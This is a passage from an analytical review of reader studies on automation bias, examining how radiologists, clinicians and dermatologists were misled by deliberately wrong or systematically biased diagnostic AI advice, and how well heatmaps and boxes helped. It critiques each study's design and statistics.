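Specificity rose when Taib's readers saw false alarms, but in Bernstein's study it fell from about 49% to between 14% and 20%. Low scores may have reassured Taib's readers, whereas Bernstein's invented AI gave only the word "Abnormal". A radiologist already half inclined to order a CT scan therefore got what looked like a second opinion in favour of it, with no hint that the case was borderline. Not knowing where the supposed abnormality was might also have mattered, but probably not much, because readers' false-positive rate was still 80.5% when the program drew a box around it.

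Bernstein and colleagues argue that wrong AI does even more harm in clinical practice. They say they placed the errors on radiographs that the radiologists were likely to read correctly, and that people are harder to mislead on such images. The first claim is true of the four cancers, but not of the eight healthy patients, for whom the radiologists already wanted a scan about half the time. The second is doubtful if the measure is the rise in the error rate, because wrong advice can raise it most for cancers that nearly everyone finds unaided. If half the radiologists would miss a faint tumour anyway, a wrong "Normal" can mislead only the other half. The experiment shows that a wrong label can make radiologists miss cancers they are able to see, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in hospitals.

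### Keeping the record and drawing a box

Bernstein's team compared the keep and delete sessions because a stored AI result can become evidence. If a radiologist disagrees with the AI and the patient turns out to have cancer, a lawyer can find the disagreement in the file. The team therefore expected radiologists to follow the AI more often when they believed the hospital would keep the AI results.

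The radiologists made more errors in the session where the results would be kept than in the one where they would be deleted, but the differences were small. The false alarm rate was 86.0% with kept results and 80.5% with deleted ones (p = 0.03), and the rate of missed cancers was 33.0% with kept results and 26.7% with deleted ones (p = 0.13). Five radiologists reading eight healthy patients make 40 readings, so the significant difference, in false alarms, amounts to about two readings. The order of the sessions probably doesn't explain the differences, since three radiologists did the keep session first and two did the delete session first.

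The legal explanation fits false alarms better than missed cancers. A radiologist who clears a patient whom the AI called abnormal takes a legal risk, but one who orders a scan for a patient whom the AI called normal takes almost none. If this explanation is right, keeping the AI results should raise false alarms and have little effect on missed cancers. Only the difference in false alarms was significant, but the estimated differences were 5.5 points for false alarms and 6.3 for missed cancers, so the data don't show that keeping the results mattered more for one than for the other. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, which Bernstein and colleagues consider its most important limitation.

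Dratsch has suggested that making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions would reduce automation bias, and Pascal Baltzer, who wrote the editorial on his study, proposes doing this by benchmarking their performance and giving them continuous feedback. Bernstein's result suggests that the effect depends on what radiologists must answer for. Having to answer for their accuracy gives them a reason to check the AI, but expecting to answer for disagreeing with it gives them a reason to agree. A hospital that keeps the AI's results may unintentionally create the second kind of accountability, although the evidence so far is two readings in 40.

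The box seemed to help more. With results kept in both sessions, missed cancers fell from 33.0% without boxes to 20.7% with them (p = 0.04). False alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, which was not significant (p = 0.19). The comparison of kept and deleted results had the same model estimates for false alarms but was significant, so neither p-value deserves much weight.

The fall in missed cancers is odd, because those four radiographs looked exactly as they had in the earlier sessions. The program drew a box only where it reported something abnormal, and it had labelled these four "Normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other radiographs saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. That is possible, but in the mammography experiments readers seemed to take a missing mark as reassurance. If the radiologists did the same here, boxes on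 the other radiographs should have made an unmarked one look safer.

A simpler explanation is that the session with boxes always came last. By then the radiologists were reading the same 90 images for the fourth time, and practice or a faint memory of some of them could have improved their readings. The same applies to the radiographs with right labels, where they found more of the cancers with boxes than without (p < 0.001), though a box around the tumour could also have helped there. The team put this session last because the boxes showed where the lesions were, and a radiologist who had seen them could have used that knowledge in later sessions. But as a result, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of the order. Giving boxes to only one of two groups of radiologists would solve the problem but require many more radiologists.

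### A real system's advice, shifted by one category

In Pesapane's 2026 study in European Radiology, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms from one centre, half of which showed cancer. There were two radiologists at each of three levels of experience. They read the mammograms in three phases at least a month apart, first unaided, then with a real system's BI-RADS-like recommendations, and finally with the same kind of recommendations plus heatmaps. The team had shifted 30% of the recommendations without telling the radiologists.

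AuntMinnieEurope reports the results as counts out of 180, a total that follows from the study's design. Thirty per cent of the 200 mammograms is 60, so six radiologists made 360 readings of them in each phase. They saw the recommendation before answering in 180 of these readings and after answering in the other 180.

| | AI advice alone | AI advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first, wrong advice followed | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
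| Advice shown second, answer changed to match wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Pesapane's team calls the errors in the upper row automation bias and those in the lower row anchoring-related revision bias. The lower row counts the times radiologists gave up their own initial answer for a wrong one. The term "anchoring" is confusing here because it usually means staying too close to a starting point.

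The two rows differ by only four readings in 180, but they don't count the same thing. Radiologists who switched to the advice after answering had first chosen a different category, while some who saw the advice first and "followed" it would have chosen the same wrong category without it. The small difference therefore doesn't establish that committing to an answer first gave the radiologists little protection.

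The radiologists' unaided ratings of these mammograms could show how many of the 65 wrong answers were due to the advice. AuntMinnieEurope gives unaided accuracy only for the mammograms whose AI recommendations the team left unchanged, and it was 86.2%. If the altered cases were equally hard and accuracy means the same thing for both, the radiologists would have got about 25 of the 180 wrong unaided. Not all of those errors would have matched the AI's wrong category, so the advice would account for at least 40 of the 65. On the same assumptions, about 155 of the 180 first answers were correct when the advice came second, and the 61 switches are about 39% of those. The advice may therefore have changed at least as many answers when it came second as when it came first.

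According to AuntMinnieEurope, the team suggests that a safer workflow may need an initial unaided reading and a record of the radiologist's first impression. Such a record would help a hospital see when the AI has changed a radiologist's mind. But in this experiment, the radiologists who gave an answer first still abandoned it for a wrong recommendation about a third of the time.

The totals of 65 and 61 also mix errors of very different importance. A move from category 1 to category 2 changes nothing for the patient, whereas a move from 4 to 3 can delay a biopsy by months.

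### Whether the heatmaps halved the errors

Both counts fell by about half with heatmaps. Pesapane's team made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a common method for neural networks that analyze images. Such a network has layers made up of many coarse maps of the image, each of which responds to some learned pattern. Grad-CAM takes one of the last layers and calculates how much a small increase in each map would raise the network's score for its answer. It weights each map by this amount, adds up the maps and discards negative values. The result, laid over the mammogram in colour, shows which regions pushed the score up.

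If the AI recommends a suspicious category but the heatmap highlights ordinary tissue, a radiologist has reason to doubt the recommendation. But Pesapane warns, in his essay on teaching radiology residents, that a heatmap shows where the model found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

The heatmaps may not have caused the whole improvement, because the phase with heatmaps came last. By then, the radiologists were reading the same 200 mammograms for the third time and had spent a whole phase with a system whose recommendations were often wrong. They may have become more accurate, or more suspicious of the AI, regardless of the heatmaps. Accuracy on the unaltered cases also rose, from 86.2% in the unaided phase to 90.1% in the phase with heatmaps, and some of that could be due to practice too.

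The other reason is how the team planted the errors. Grad-CAM explains the network's own output. If the team changed the recommended category but not the heatmap, the radiologists saw a wrong category next to an explanation of the original one, and the mismatch may have alerted them to the error. When a real system makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and is more likely to match the wrong answer. A test with genuine errors could therefore find a smaller benefit.

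The adjusted odds ratios are also puzzling, because the raw counts imply that heatmaps had a much stronger effect. AuntMinnieEurope gives adjusted ratios of 0.56 for advice shown first and 0.61 for advice shown second. When advice was shown first, radiologists followed wrong advice 65 times and did not follow it 115 times without heatmaps, compared with 32 and 148 times with them. Dividing the first number in each pair by the second gives odds of 0.57 and 0.22, and a raw odds ratio of 0.38. The same calculation for advice shown second gives 0.41.

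Adjusting for differences between readers or cases is unlikely to explain why the odds ratios moved closer to 1. All six radiologists read every mammogram in every phase, so the phases were already balanced on both. In this type of model, such an adjustment also normally moves an odds ratio further from 1.

The published odds ratios probably don't match the counts because the models were fitted to more than the altered readings, perhaps to all 200 mammograms, or to a somewhat different outcome. For advice shown first, the published confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.71. An interval calculated from the 360 raw readings, treated as independent, runs from about 0.23 to 0.62, which is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios. Halving the width of an interval normally takes about four times as much data. Reading the same cases in both phases can narrow an interval somewhat,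 but seldom by that much. The counts are the better guide to how often these radiologists followed the planted errors, though both the counts and the odds ratios show that they did so less often in the last phase.

Other experiments are less encouraging about heatmaps. Dratsch's readers had a heatmap available for every mammogram and still gave mostly wrong ratings when the AI suggestion was wrong. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that a heatmap alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy.

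### How the designs affect the results

The table sets the three experiments side by side.

| | Dratsch | Bernstein | Pesapane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers analyzed | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| Planted error | A wrong BI-RADS category | "Normal" and "Abnormal" reversed | A real recommendation shifted by one category |
| Share of advice made wrong | 12 of 40, after 10 right suggestions | 12 of 90 | 60 of 200 |
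| Unaided reading | None | Same images, always first | Same images, first phase |
| Main result | Right-wrong gap of 37 to 60 points | Loss of 18 to 35 points against unaided reading | Wrong advice followed in about a third of readings |

Bernstein's errors were the largest, because each one reversed a yes-or-no result. Radiologists missed Bernstein's four cancers in about a third of readings when the AI's result was kept and there were no boxes, though nearly everyone had found them unaided. Radiologists followed a similar share of Pesapane's altered recommendations. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that large errors are easier to resist than small ones, such as a shift of one category. The simplicity of the answer may be part of the reason, since a radiologist who gets the single word "Normal" can check it only against the image.

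When the AI's suggestion was wrong, about 73% of ratings were wrong on average across Dratsch's 27 readers, while Pesapane's radiologists followed 36% of the altered recommendations. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because Dratsch's figure includes every wrong rating, whether or not it matched the AI's suggestion, and also includes mistakes the readers would have made anyway. The readers differed too. Twenty-two of Dratsch's 27 had on average about a year or less of practice with mammograms, and all of them had just seen the program get ten mammograms in a row right. Any of these could have raised Dratsch's figure, so the two percentages are weak evidence on whether a one-category error is less persuasive than the errors Dratsch's team planted.

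The frequency of errors varied less than the table suggests. Pesapane's team left 70% of the real system's output unchanged, and a real system also makes mistakes, so the radiologists may have received wrong advice on more than 30% of the mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the team considers even 30% far above the error rate of a system in clinical use. Bernstein's invented AI was wrong least often and still misled the radiologists badly, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show whether frequent errors make readers warier. None of the three teams varied the share of wrong advice within its own experiment.

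## Randomised surveys with chest radiographs and biased models

In Bernstein's study, five radiologists each read 90 radiographs. Two other teams sent online surveys to hundreds of clinicians and gave each only eight or nine patient cases. With so many participants, they could show different versions of the advice to randomly chosen groups. One team tested whether doctors follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine, and the other tested what happens when a model is always wrong about the same kind of patient.

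### The same advice from a machine and from a colleague

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. The second group often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. All participants saw the same eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short patient history and written advice that gave findings and a diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two. The wrong diagnoses came with plausible supporting findings.

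Some participants read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The survey described both as performing on par with experts. The team randomized which two cases came with wrong advice for each participant. Every case therefore appeared with right advice for some people and wrong advice for others, so differences in case difficulty can't explain the results, though they might in Dratsch's experiment.

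Participants then agreed with the diagnosis, agreed with a slight modification, or disagreed and gave their own. The team counted either form of agreement as correct when the advice was right, and disagreement as correct when the advice was wrong. The accuracy figures in the table were calculated from the published gaps in accuracy between right and wrong advice and the shares of participants who rejected both or neither of the wrong diagnoses.

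| | 138 radiologists | 127 other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 39 (28%) | 22 (17%) |
| Rejected one | 61 (44%) | 52 (41%) |
| Rejected neither | 38 (28%) | 53 (42%) |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Accuracy with right advice | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| Right-wrong gap | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |

The survey by Gaube and colleagues is good evidence of how often doctors accept wrong advice, but very weak evidence that some doctors are more easily misled than others in their specialty. The researchers call people who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and write that some physicians were consistently so, but each person saw only two wrong diagnoses. If every radiologist had the same 50.4% chance of rejecting each one, about 34 of the 138 would have accepted both by chance, and 38 did. The same calculation for the other physicians gives about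 49, and the actual number was 53.

Radiologists distinguished right advice from wrong much better than the other physicians did, even though the gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice was almost the same in both groups. With this scoring, accuracy with right advice is the rate at which people agreed, and accuracy with wrong advice is the rate at which they disagreed. The gap therefore widens whenever people agree more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. Radiologists agreed with 90.5% of the right diagnoses and 49.6% of the wrong ones, a difference of 41 points. The other physicians agreed with 75.3% and 62.2%, a difference of 13 points. On a quality scale from 1 to 7, radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower.

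The scoring also overstates the participants' accuracy, because someone who rejected a wrong diagnosis and replaced it with another wrong one still counted as correct. Nobody read the cases unaided, so the gaps have the same limitation as Dratsch's.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy on every case, but the drop was large on two cases that test known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Radiologists often miss abnormalities there even without advice. A reader who doesn't know to check these places has little basis for rejecting a confident wrong diagnosis.

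### Why the label made so little difference

The stated source of the advice had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from the AI, but there was no sign that they followed it less.

The same wrong diagnosis seems to have misled about as many physicians under Dr. Johnson's name as it did when attributed to AI. The simplest explanation is that physicians defer to a plausible diagnosis from any source they believe to be competent, rather than to machines in particular. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis given in advance anchors the reader, who then looks for features that fit it. This can happen whether the diagnosis comes from a colleague or a computer.

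A colleague's wrong opinion would therefore probably have caused some of what Dratsch, Bernstein and Pesapane measured as automation bias. That doesn't make AI errors less harmful. As Gaube and colleagues point out, doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and they can question the answer. But software can offer a diagnosis for every image before anyone has looked at it.

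The two labels in the survey may still have had different effects. For radiologists, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published estimate and its standard error runs from slightly lower odds of a correct answer under one label than under the other to odds about 2.2 times as high. The second readers in the breast-screening study corrected an AI's errors more often than a colleague's, perhaps because that AI gave more false alarms. Gaube's participants had only a one-sentence description from which to judge how good their adviser was.

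Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared the labels again with 222 physicians, this time using only correct advice. They also varied whether the abnormality's location was marked on the X-ray. The analysis covers six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal, with nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the marks from another.

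The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.04) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12). With the AI label, accuracy was 4.2 points higher among internal and emergency physicians and 3.2 points higher among radiologists, though neither difference was significant on its own. When the team analyzed both groups together, the AI label multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.1 on X-rays without marks (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6) and by about 1.2 on X-rays with marks.

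The AI label clearly did not make these physicians less receptive to the advice, and it may have made them more receptive. The abstract also reports that they rated AI advice more highly than human advice, but the results section gives a difference of 0.03 points on the seven-point scale (p = 0.77).

The follow-up can't show how physicians respond to wrong advice, because all of its advice was right. A physician who agreed with every suggestion would get every case right, so anything that makes physicians more likely to agree looks like an improvement, even if it would also make them accept more errors. The follow-up therefore leaves open whether a mark on a healthy patch of lung would help a doctor dismiss a false alarm or lead the doctor to believe that something is there.

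### Three models built to be wrong about one kind of patient

The wrong diagnoses in Gaube's first survey had nothing in common. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan instead studied systematically biased models, which err in a consistent direction for an identifiable group of patients or images.

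The patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer supply the body with enough oxygen. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) are common causes, and a patient can have more than one of them. Doctors need to know which, because they treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids.

According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took the survey. Each saw nine vignettes, short case descriptions that gave a patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged separately whether each of the three diseases was a cause. The first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with AI predictions and the last with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. A standard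 model made the predictions in three of the six AI vignettes, and a biased model made them in the other three.

The study's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes three biased models. The first always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The second did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. The third predicted COPD whenever the team had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw predictions from only one of these models, which gave the standard predictions for the other two diseases.

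The team also randomized participants to see the predictions alone or with heatmaps. Gotkine (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, gives an unaided accuracy of 73.0%. The table shows the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions alone (231 clinicians) | Predictions with heatmaps (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
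| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Unlike Gaube's gap, the 11.3-point loss is measured against unaided reading, and it is about four times as large as the gain from the standard model. However, no clinician judged the same patient both with and without AI, so the comparison assumes that the patients in the unaided vignettes were about as difficult as the others. The unaided vignettes also always came first, so tiredness could explain a little of the loss, but not much, because the same clinicians did better with the standard model's predictions than they had unaided.

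The 11.3-point drop in accuracy may greatly understate the effect of the wrong predictions. The registration defines accuracy as the share of all diagnostic assessments that are correct, and clinicians made three assessments per patient, only one of which concerned the disease the model was biased about. If the drop is averaged over all three, and clinicians judged the other two diseases as well as they had unaided, their accuracy on the third fell by about 34 points.

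The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, which is what would happen if doctors copied the model. A model that reports pneumonia in every patient over 80 misses no cases in that age group, so its only errors there are false positives. Doctors who copy it will diagnose pneumonia in elderly patients who are short of breath for some other reason, and may leave the real cause untreated if they look no further.

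### Heatmaps that showed the model's mistake

Jabbour's team made its heatmaps with Grad-CAM, as Pesapane's group did, and showed one whenever the model scored a disease above 50 out of 100. The heatmaps showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for patients over 80 highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model after seeing them.

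Heatmaps did not particularly help clinicians recognize a faulty model. With the biased model, diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when clinicians saw heatmaps and 11.3 when they did not, and the difference of about two points was not significant. The heatmaps made a similarly small difference when the standard model gave the advice.

Jabbour's study is a better test of heatmaps than Pesapane's, in which the heatmaps always came last and may not have matched the altered recommendations. It compared two randomly chosen groups of more than 200 clinicians who saw the vignettes at the same stage of the survey, and its heatmaps came from models that had learned the wrong feature.

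The participants also differ, which limits what the result shows about radiologists. Jabbour's clinicians treat patients and don't interpret X-rays for a living. To use the heatmap, they had to know what the colours meant, recognize that the coloured area was irrelevant to the disease, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Jabbour identifies the first step as the problem, saying that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A radiologist might immediately find a pneumonia heatmap centred on bone absurd, but Jabbour's survey can't show whether they would.

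### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A model that is wrong about one patient in ten has an overall accuracy of 90%, whether its errors are spread evenly across patients or concentrated in one group. If a tenth of the patients are over 80 and all the errors concern them, the model is wrong about every patient over 80 and right about everyone younger. A hospital that checks only overall accuracy will not see this, and doctors who follow the model's advice will repeatedly harm the older group.

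Such biases can arise unintentionally. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, told the University of Michigan that if doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn to treat being female as a sign of low risk. That model would miss disease, whereas the biased models in Jabbour's experiment reported too much of it.

Consistent errors also have the advantage that a reader could learn their pattern. A doctor who knew that the model always predicts pneumonia in patients over 80 could ignore the model for those patients and still use it for the rest. Scattered errors follow no such pattern, so the doctor would have to check every prediction.

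Clinicians in Jabbour's survey had almost no chance to learn the pattern, because they saw the biased model's advice on only three patients, mixed with the standard model's advice on three others. To notice a problem with older patients, a doctor has to see many of them, find out what was wrong with them and think of age as the common factor. Even then, some patterns would be hard to spot. Age and weight appear in the patient's notes, but a doctor may not be able to see a filter applied to an X-ray or a real difference in how two hospitals process their images.

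A later experiment from the same group shows that unplanned errors also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 259 clinicians about patients with respiratory failure, this time using the genuine errors of a standard model. They looked only at the treatment decisions for which they had classed the model's prediction as potentially harmful. About 89% of these predictions were wrong. Clinicians chose correctly in 62% of these decisions when unaided (95% confidence interval 47 to 75) and 50% when they saw the predictions (36 to 65). The intervals overlap because some patients are much harder than others, which affects both figures, but the 12-point difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

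Biased predictions were probably considerably more harmful than genuine errors, although the losses were similar, at 11.3 and 12 points respectively. The 12-point loss comes almost entirely from decisions on which the model was wrong, whereas the 11.3-point loss probably covers two standard predictions for every biased one. One possible reason for the greater harm is that the biased models always gave the disease a high score, while a standard model's errors can include scores close to 50, which are easier to doubt.

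Clinicians gave treatment in 55% of the decisions where the patient didn't need it, compared with 40% unaided, and withheld it in 41% of the decisions where the patient did, compared with 31% unaided.

The 2025 survey mainly tested a remedy called selective prediction, in which the software hides predictions that are likely to do harm. For 134 of the clinicians, the researchers replaced the potentially harmful predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". Unnecessary treatment returned to 41%, about the unaided level, but clinicians still withheld necessary treatment 42% of the time, as often as those who saw the wrong predictions. They seem to have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent, although all of them had ticked a statement saying that it was not. Mammogram readers apparently make the same inference when the software leaves a cancer unmarked.

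### What a short survey can establish

Random assignment makes these surveys good for comparing two versions of the same advice. Radiologists who saw Dr. Johnson's name and those who saw CHEST-AI should have differed on average only in the name they saw, and the same is true of clinicians with and without heatmaps. With more than 100 people in each group in Jabbour's surveys, one unusual reader can't change the result, as one easily could among Bernstein's five. Hundreds of clinicians with different training, in hospitals across many states, also represent doctors in general better than a few colleagues from one department.

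The number of patients is a weaker point, as in Taib's study. Gaube's radiologists judged 276 wrong diagnoses in total, but these came from only eight X-rays. Jabbour's 2025 survey drew on 45 patients, and variation among them partly explains its wide confidence intervals.

The surveys also gave each doctor too few cases to show how trust changes over time. A quarter of the advice Gaube's participants saw was wrong, and half of the AI vignettes in Jabbour's surveys included predictions that the researchers expected to mislead. In a hospital, a doctor might see a program succeed hundreds of times before it fails, and trust it more as a result. A doctor might also discover its weaknesses when patients don't respond to treatment.

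The answers also had no consequences for real patients. Gaube and colleagues told participants to expect eight cases in 10 to 15 minutes and offered entry into a raffle, while the 2025 survey offered a $50 gift card for nine patients in about 20 minutes. Both allowed around two minutes per patient, including the questions. People responsible for a real patient might check more carefully, order another test or ask a colleague, so the surveys may overestimate how often they would follow a wrong suggestion. But hospital doctors also work while tired and interrupted, which could make them rely on the software more.

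The surveys show that wrong advice can change trained clinicians' answers, and they allow a fair comparison between ways of presenting it, but they don't measure how often this happens on a ward or how many patients are harmed. Both teams acknowledge that their participants were younger or less experienced than doctors in general, so the surveys may overstate the effect if less experienced doctors are easier to mislead.

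### Whether people keep a bias after the AI is gone

People who work with a biased model for long enough might learn its pattern and avoid its errors, or they might learn to make the same errors themselves. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this with lay volunteers and a made-up disease in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*.

The volunteers looked at squares filled with dark and light dots, presented as cells in a tissue sample, and had to decide which colour was more common. For half of them, a majority of dark cells meant that the patient had the disease, and for the others it meant the opposite. An invented AI labelled each sample positive or negative. It was right about every sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. A volunteer who had learned that dark means disease would see the AI call these samples positive, although most of their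 cells were light.

The task was easy. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second and third experiments, with about 200 online volunteers each, added a second phase. The table shows the share of the misleading samples that each group got wrong.

| | First phase | Second phase |
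|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

The bias persisted after the AI was removed. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI still had an error rate 13 percentage points higher than people who had never used it. In the third, the error rate of people who had used the AI hardly fell. Practising without the AI first didn't protect people, since that group's error rate rose from 7% to 37% as soon as the advice appeared.

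The results fit better with the idea that these volunteers had learned a new rule than with the idea that they were slow to go back to counting for themselves. An AI that calls samples with 40% dark cells positive and those with 30% negative behaves as if the dividing line were between 30% and 40%, instead of at 50%. Someone who picked up this rule would also call a sample with equal numbers of dark and light cells positive. Vicente and Matute included five such samples in the phase without AI, and people who had already used the AI classified more of them in the direction of its bias than people who had not, with averages of 2.9 against 2.2 in the second experiment and 3.7 against 2.7 in the third.

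Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the second experiment, 58% of the people who had used the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice, and in the third, 81% of participants did. People also differed widely in how many of these errors they made. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages, which suggests that many volunteers made few or none while others followed the AI nearly every time.

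Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their experiments don't show this, because the second phase took place in the same session. It is also uncertain whether doctors would learn a bias in the same way. The volunteers had learned their rule minutes earlier and knew nothing else about the disease, whereas a doctor knows that being over 80 is not a symptom of pneumonia. But the volunteers could check every answer by looking at the colours, which a doctor can't do with an ambiguous X-ray.

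Vicente and Matute (2026) tried to prevent the effect in a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Volunteers adopted less of the bias when told in the instructions that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, which means the same thing. A general warning about errors and biases also helped. But people who used the AI after receiving the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

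The 2026 experiments also compared an AI that made only false-positive errors with one that made only false-negative errors, and found no significant difference. In the mammography studies with genuine errors, only the false negatives misled readers. The results may differ partly because Vicente and Matute's AI displayed a verdict on every sample instead of leaving some unmarked.

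## Skin images read with wrong AI diagnoses

In most experiments with skin images, the reader diagnoses each photograph before seeing the AI's advice about it. This gives a better baseline than Gaube's first survey, which had no unaided readings, or Jabbour's study, in which clinicians judged different patients with and without AI. The losses in accuracy from wrong advice still range from about one percentage point to 24.

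### Seven diagnoses with switched probabilities

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues used DermaChallenge, a website developed at the Medical University of Vienna for diagnosing skin images on a phone or tablet. They trained a neural network to sort pigmented lesions into seven diagnoses. Three are cancers or their early forms: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group made up of actinic keratoses and intraepithelial carcinomas. The other four, including ordinary moles, are harmless. The network correctly diagnosed 80.3% of the images in a standard test set.

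The 302 readers came from 41 countries. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, a quarter were dermatologists in training, and most of the rest were general practitioners. They diagnosed images in batches of 28, with four examples of each diagnosis, first on their own and then with one of four displays.

| Display | What the reader saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities | The network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
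| Malignancy score | A single probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement |
| Similar images | Lesions with known diagnoses that the network rated as similar | No improvement |
| Crowd probabilities | How often earlier human readers had chosen each diagnosis | Rose |

A single malignancy score doesn't show which of seven diagnoses to choose. With similar images, readers had to work out the diagnosis by comparison, which took 16.5 seconds on average, against 4.6 seconds with the AI probabilities. They also opened fewer of the images as the test went on. AI probabilities from newer software have helped readers too. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that accuracy rose from 69% to 80% among 41 clinicians choosing between seven classes of pigmented lesion.

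In a follow-up in early 2020, 155 readers saw only the AI probabilities. Each round included seven images with the network's real output, two with altered output and eight photographs that patients had taken themselves. To alter the output, the team took images for which the network had ranked the correct diagnosis first and rearranged the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked first instead.

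Compared with reading unaided, the median reader's accuracy was 9.5 percentage points higher with the real AI output and 6.3 points lower with the altered output (p < 0.001 for both). A reader who saw only two altered images could lose only 0, 50 or 100 points, so many readers must have completed several rounds to produce a median loss of 6.3.

Tschandl and colleagues report these changes but not the underlying accuracy, so it isn't clear how many of the altered images readers diagnosed correctly at first. The 63.6% from the earlier experiment is only a rough guide, because the altered images were ones that the network could diagnose and were probably easier than average for people too.

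The team also plotted the results for five levels of experience, from less than a year with a dermatoscope to more than ten years, and found that wrong advice could mislead every group. The most experienced group had only 14 readers, which is enough to show that experts can be misled but too few to measure how much better they resist wrong advice.

The earlier experiment provides more evidence on this point, although its advice was the network's real output. The least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses after seeing the advice, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts gained 13.4 points on images where they were unsure and nothing where they were confident. The team inferred confidence from speed, counting an answer as confident if the reader gave it faster than their own average.

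### How realistic the altered output was

The altered output differs from a genuine error in two ways that have opposite effects. A real network tends to confuse lesions that look alike, whereas a random wrong diagnosis might label a brown mole as a blood-vessel growth. Readers can dismiss that at a glance, so this experiment would underestimate the loss caused by genuine errors.

But the wrong diagnosis probably also came with too much confidence. The team altered only images that the network had got right, and if it swapped two probabilities, the wrong diagnosis received the correct one's high probability. In the earlier experiment, readers were more likely to switch when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than theirs. When they kept their own diagnosis against the network's advice, the network had usually ranked it second or third. In a genuine error, the network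 may well rank the correct diagnosis second, which gives a reader some support for it, but a swap could put it last.

Wrong diagnoses are also more common outside the laboratory than the network's test score suggests. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a commentary on this field, points out that in a reader study someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed the lesions. Tschandl's team also ran the network on photographs that patients had taken at home. It correctly diagnosed 53.9% of those that were of poor quality or showed kinds of lesion missing from its training images, such as cancers without pigment, and 76.2% of the others.

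### How accuracy can rise while dermatologists give up right answers

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, set a simpler task and used the errors the AI actually made. Twelve German dermatologists, all co-authors of the paper, each received a different set of 100 images, 1,200 in total. They knew that half the images showed melanomas and half showed moles. A biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. The dermatologists went through their set first without the AI, then again with a neural network's diagnosis, its confidence and their own earlier answer on the screen.

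The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, mostly because their sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%. Their specificity hardly changed. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* cites a meta-analysis in which AI support similarly raised clinicians' sensitivity for skin cancer, from about 75% to 81%.

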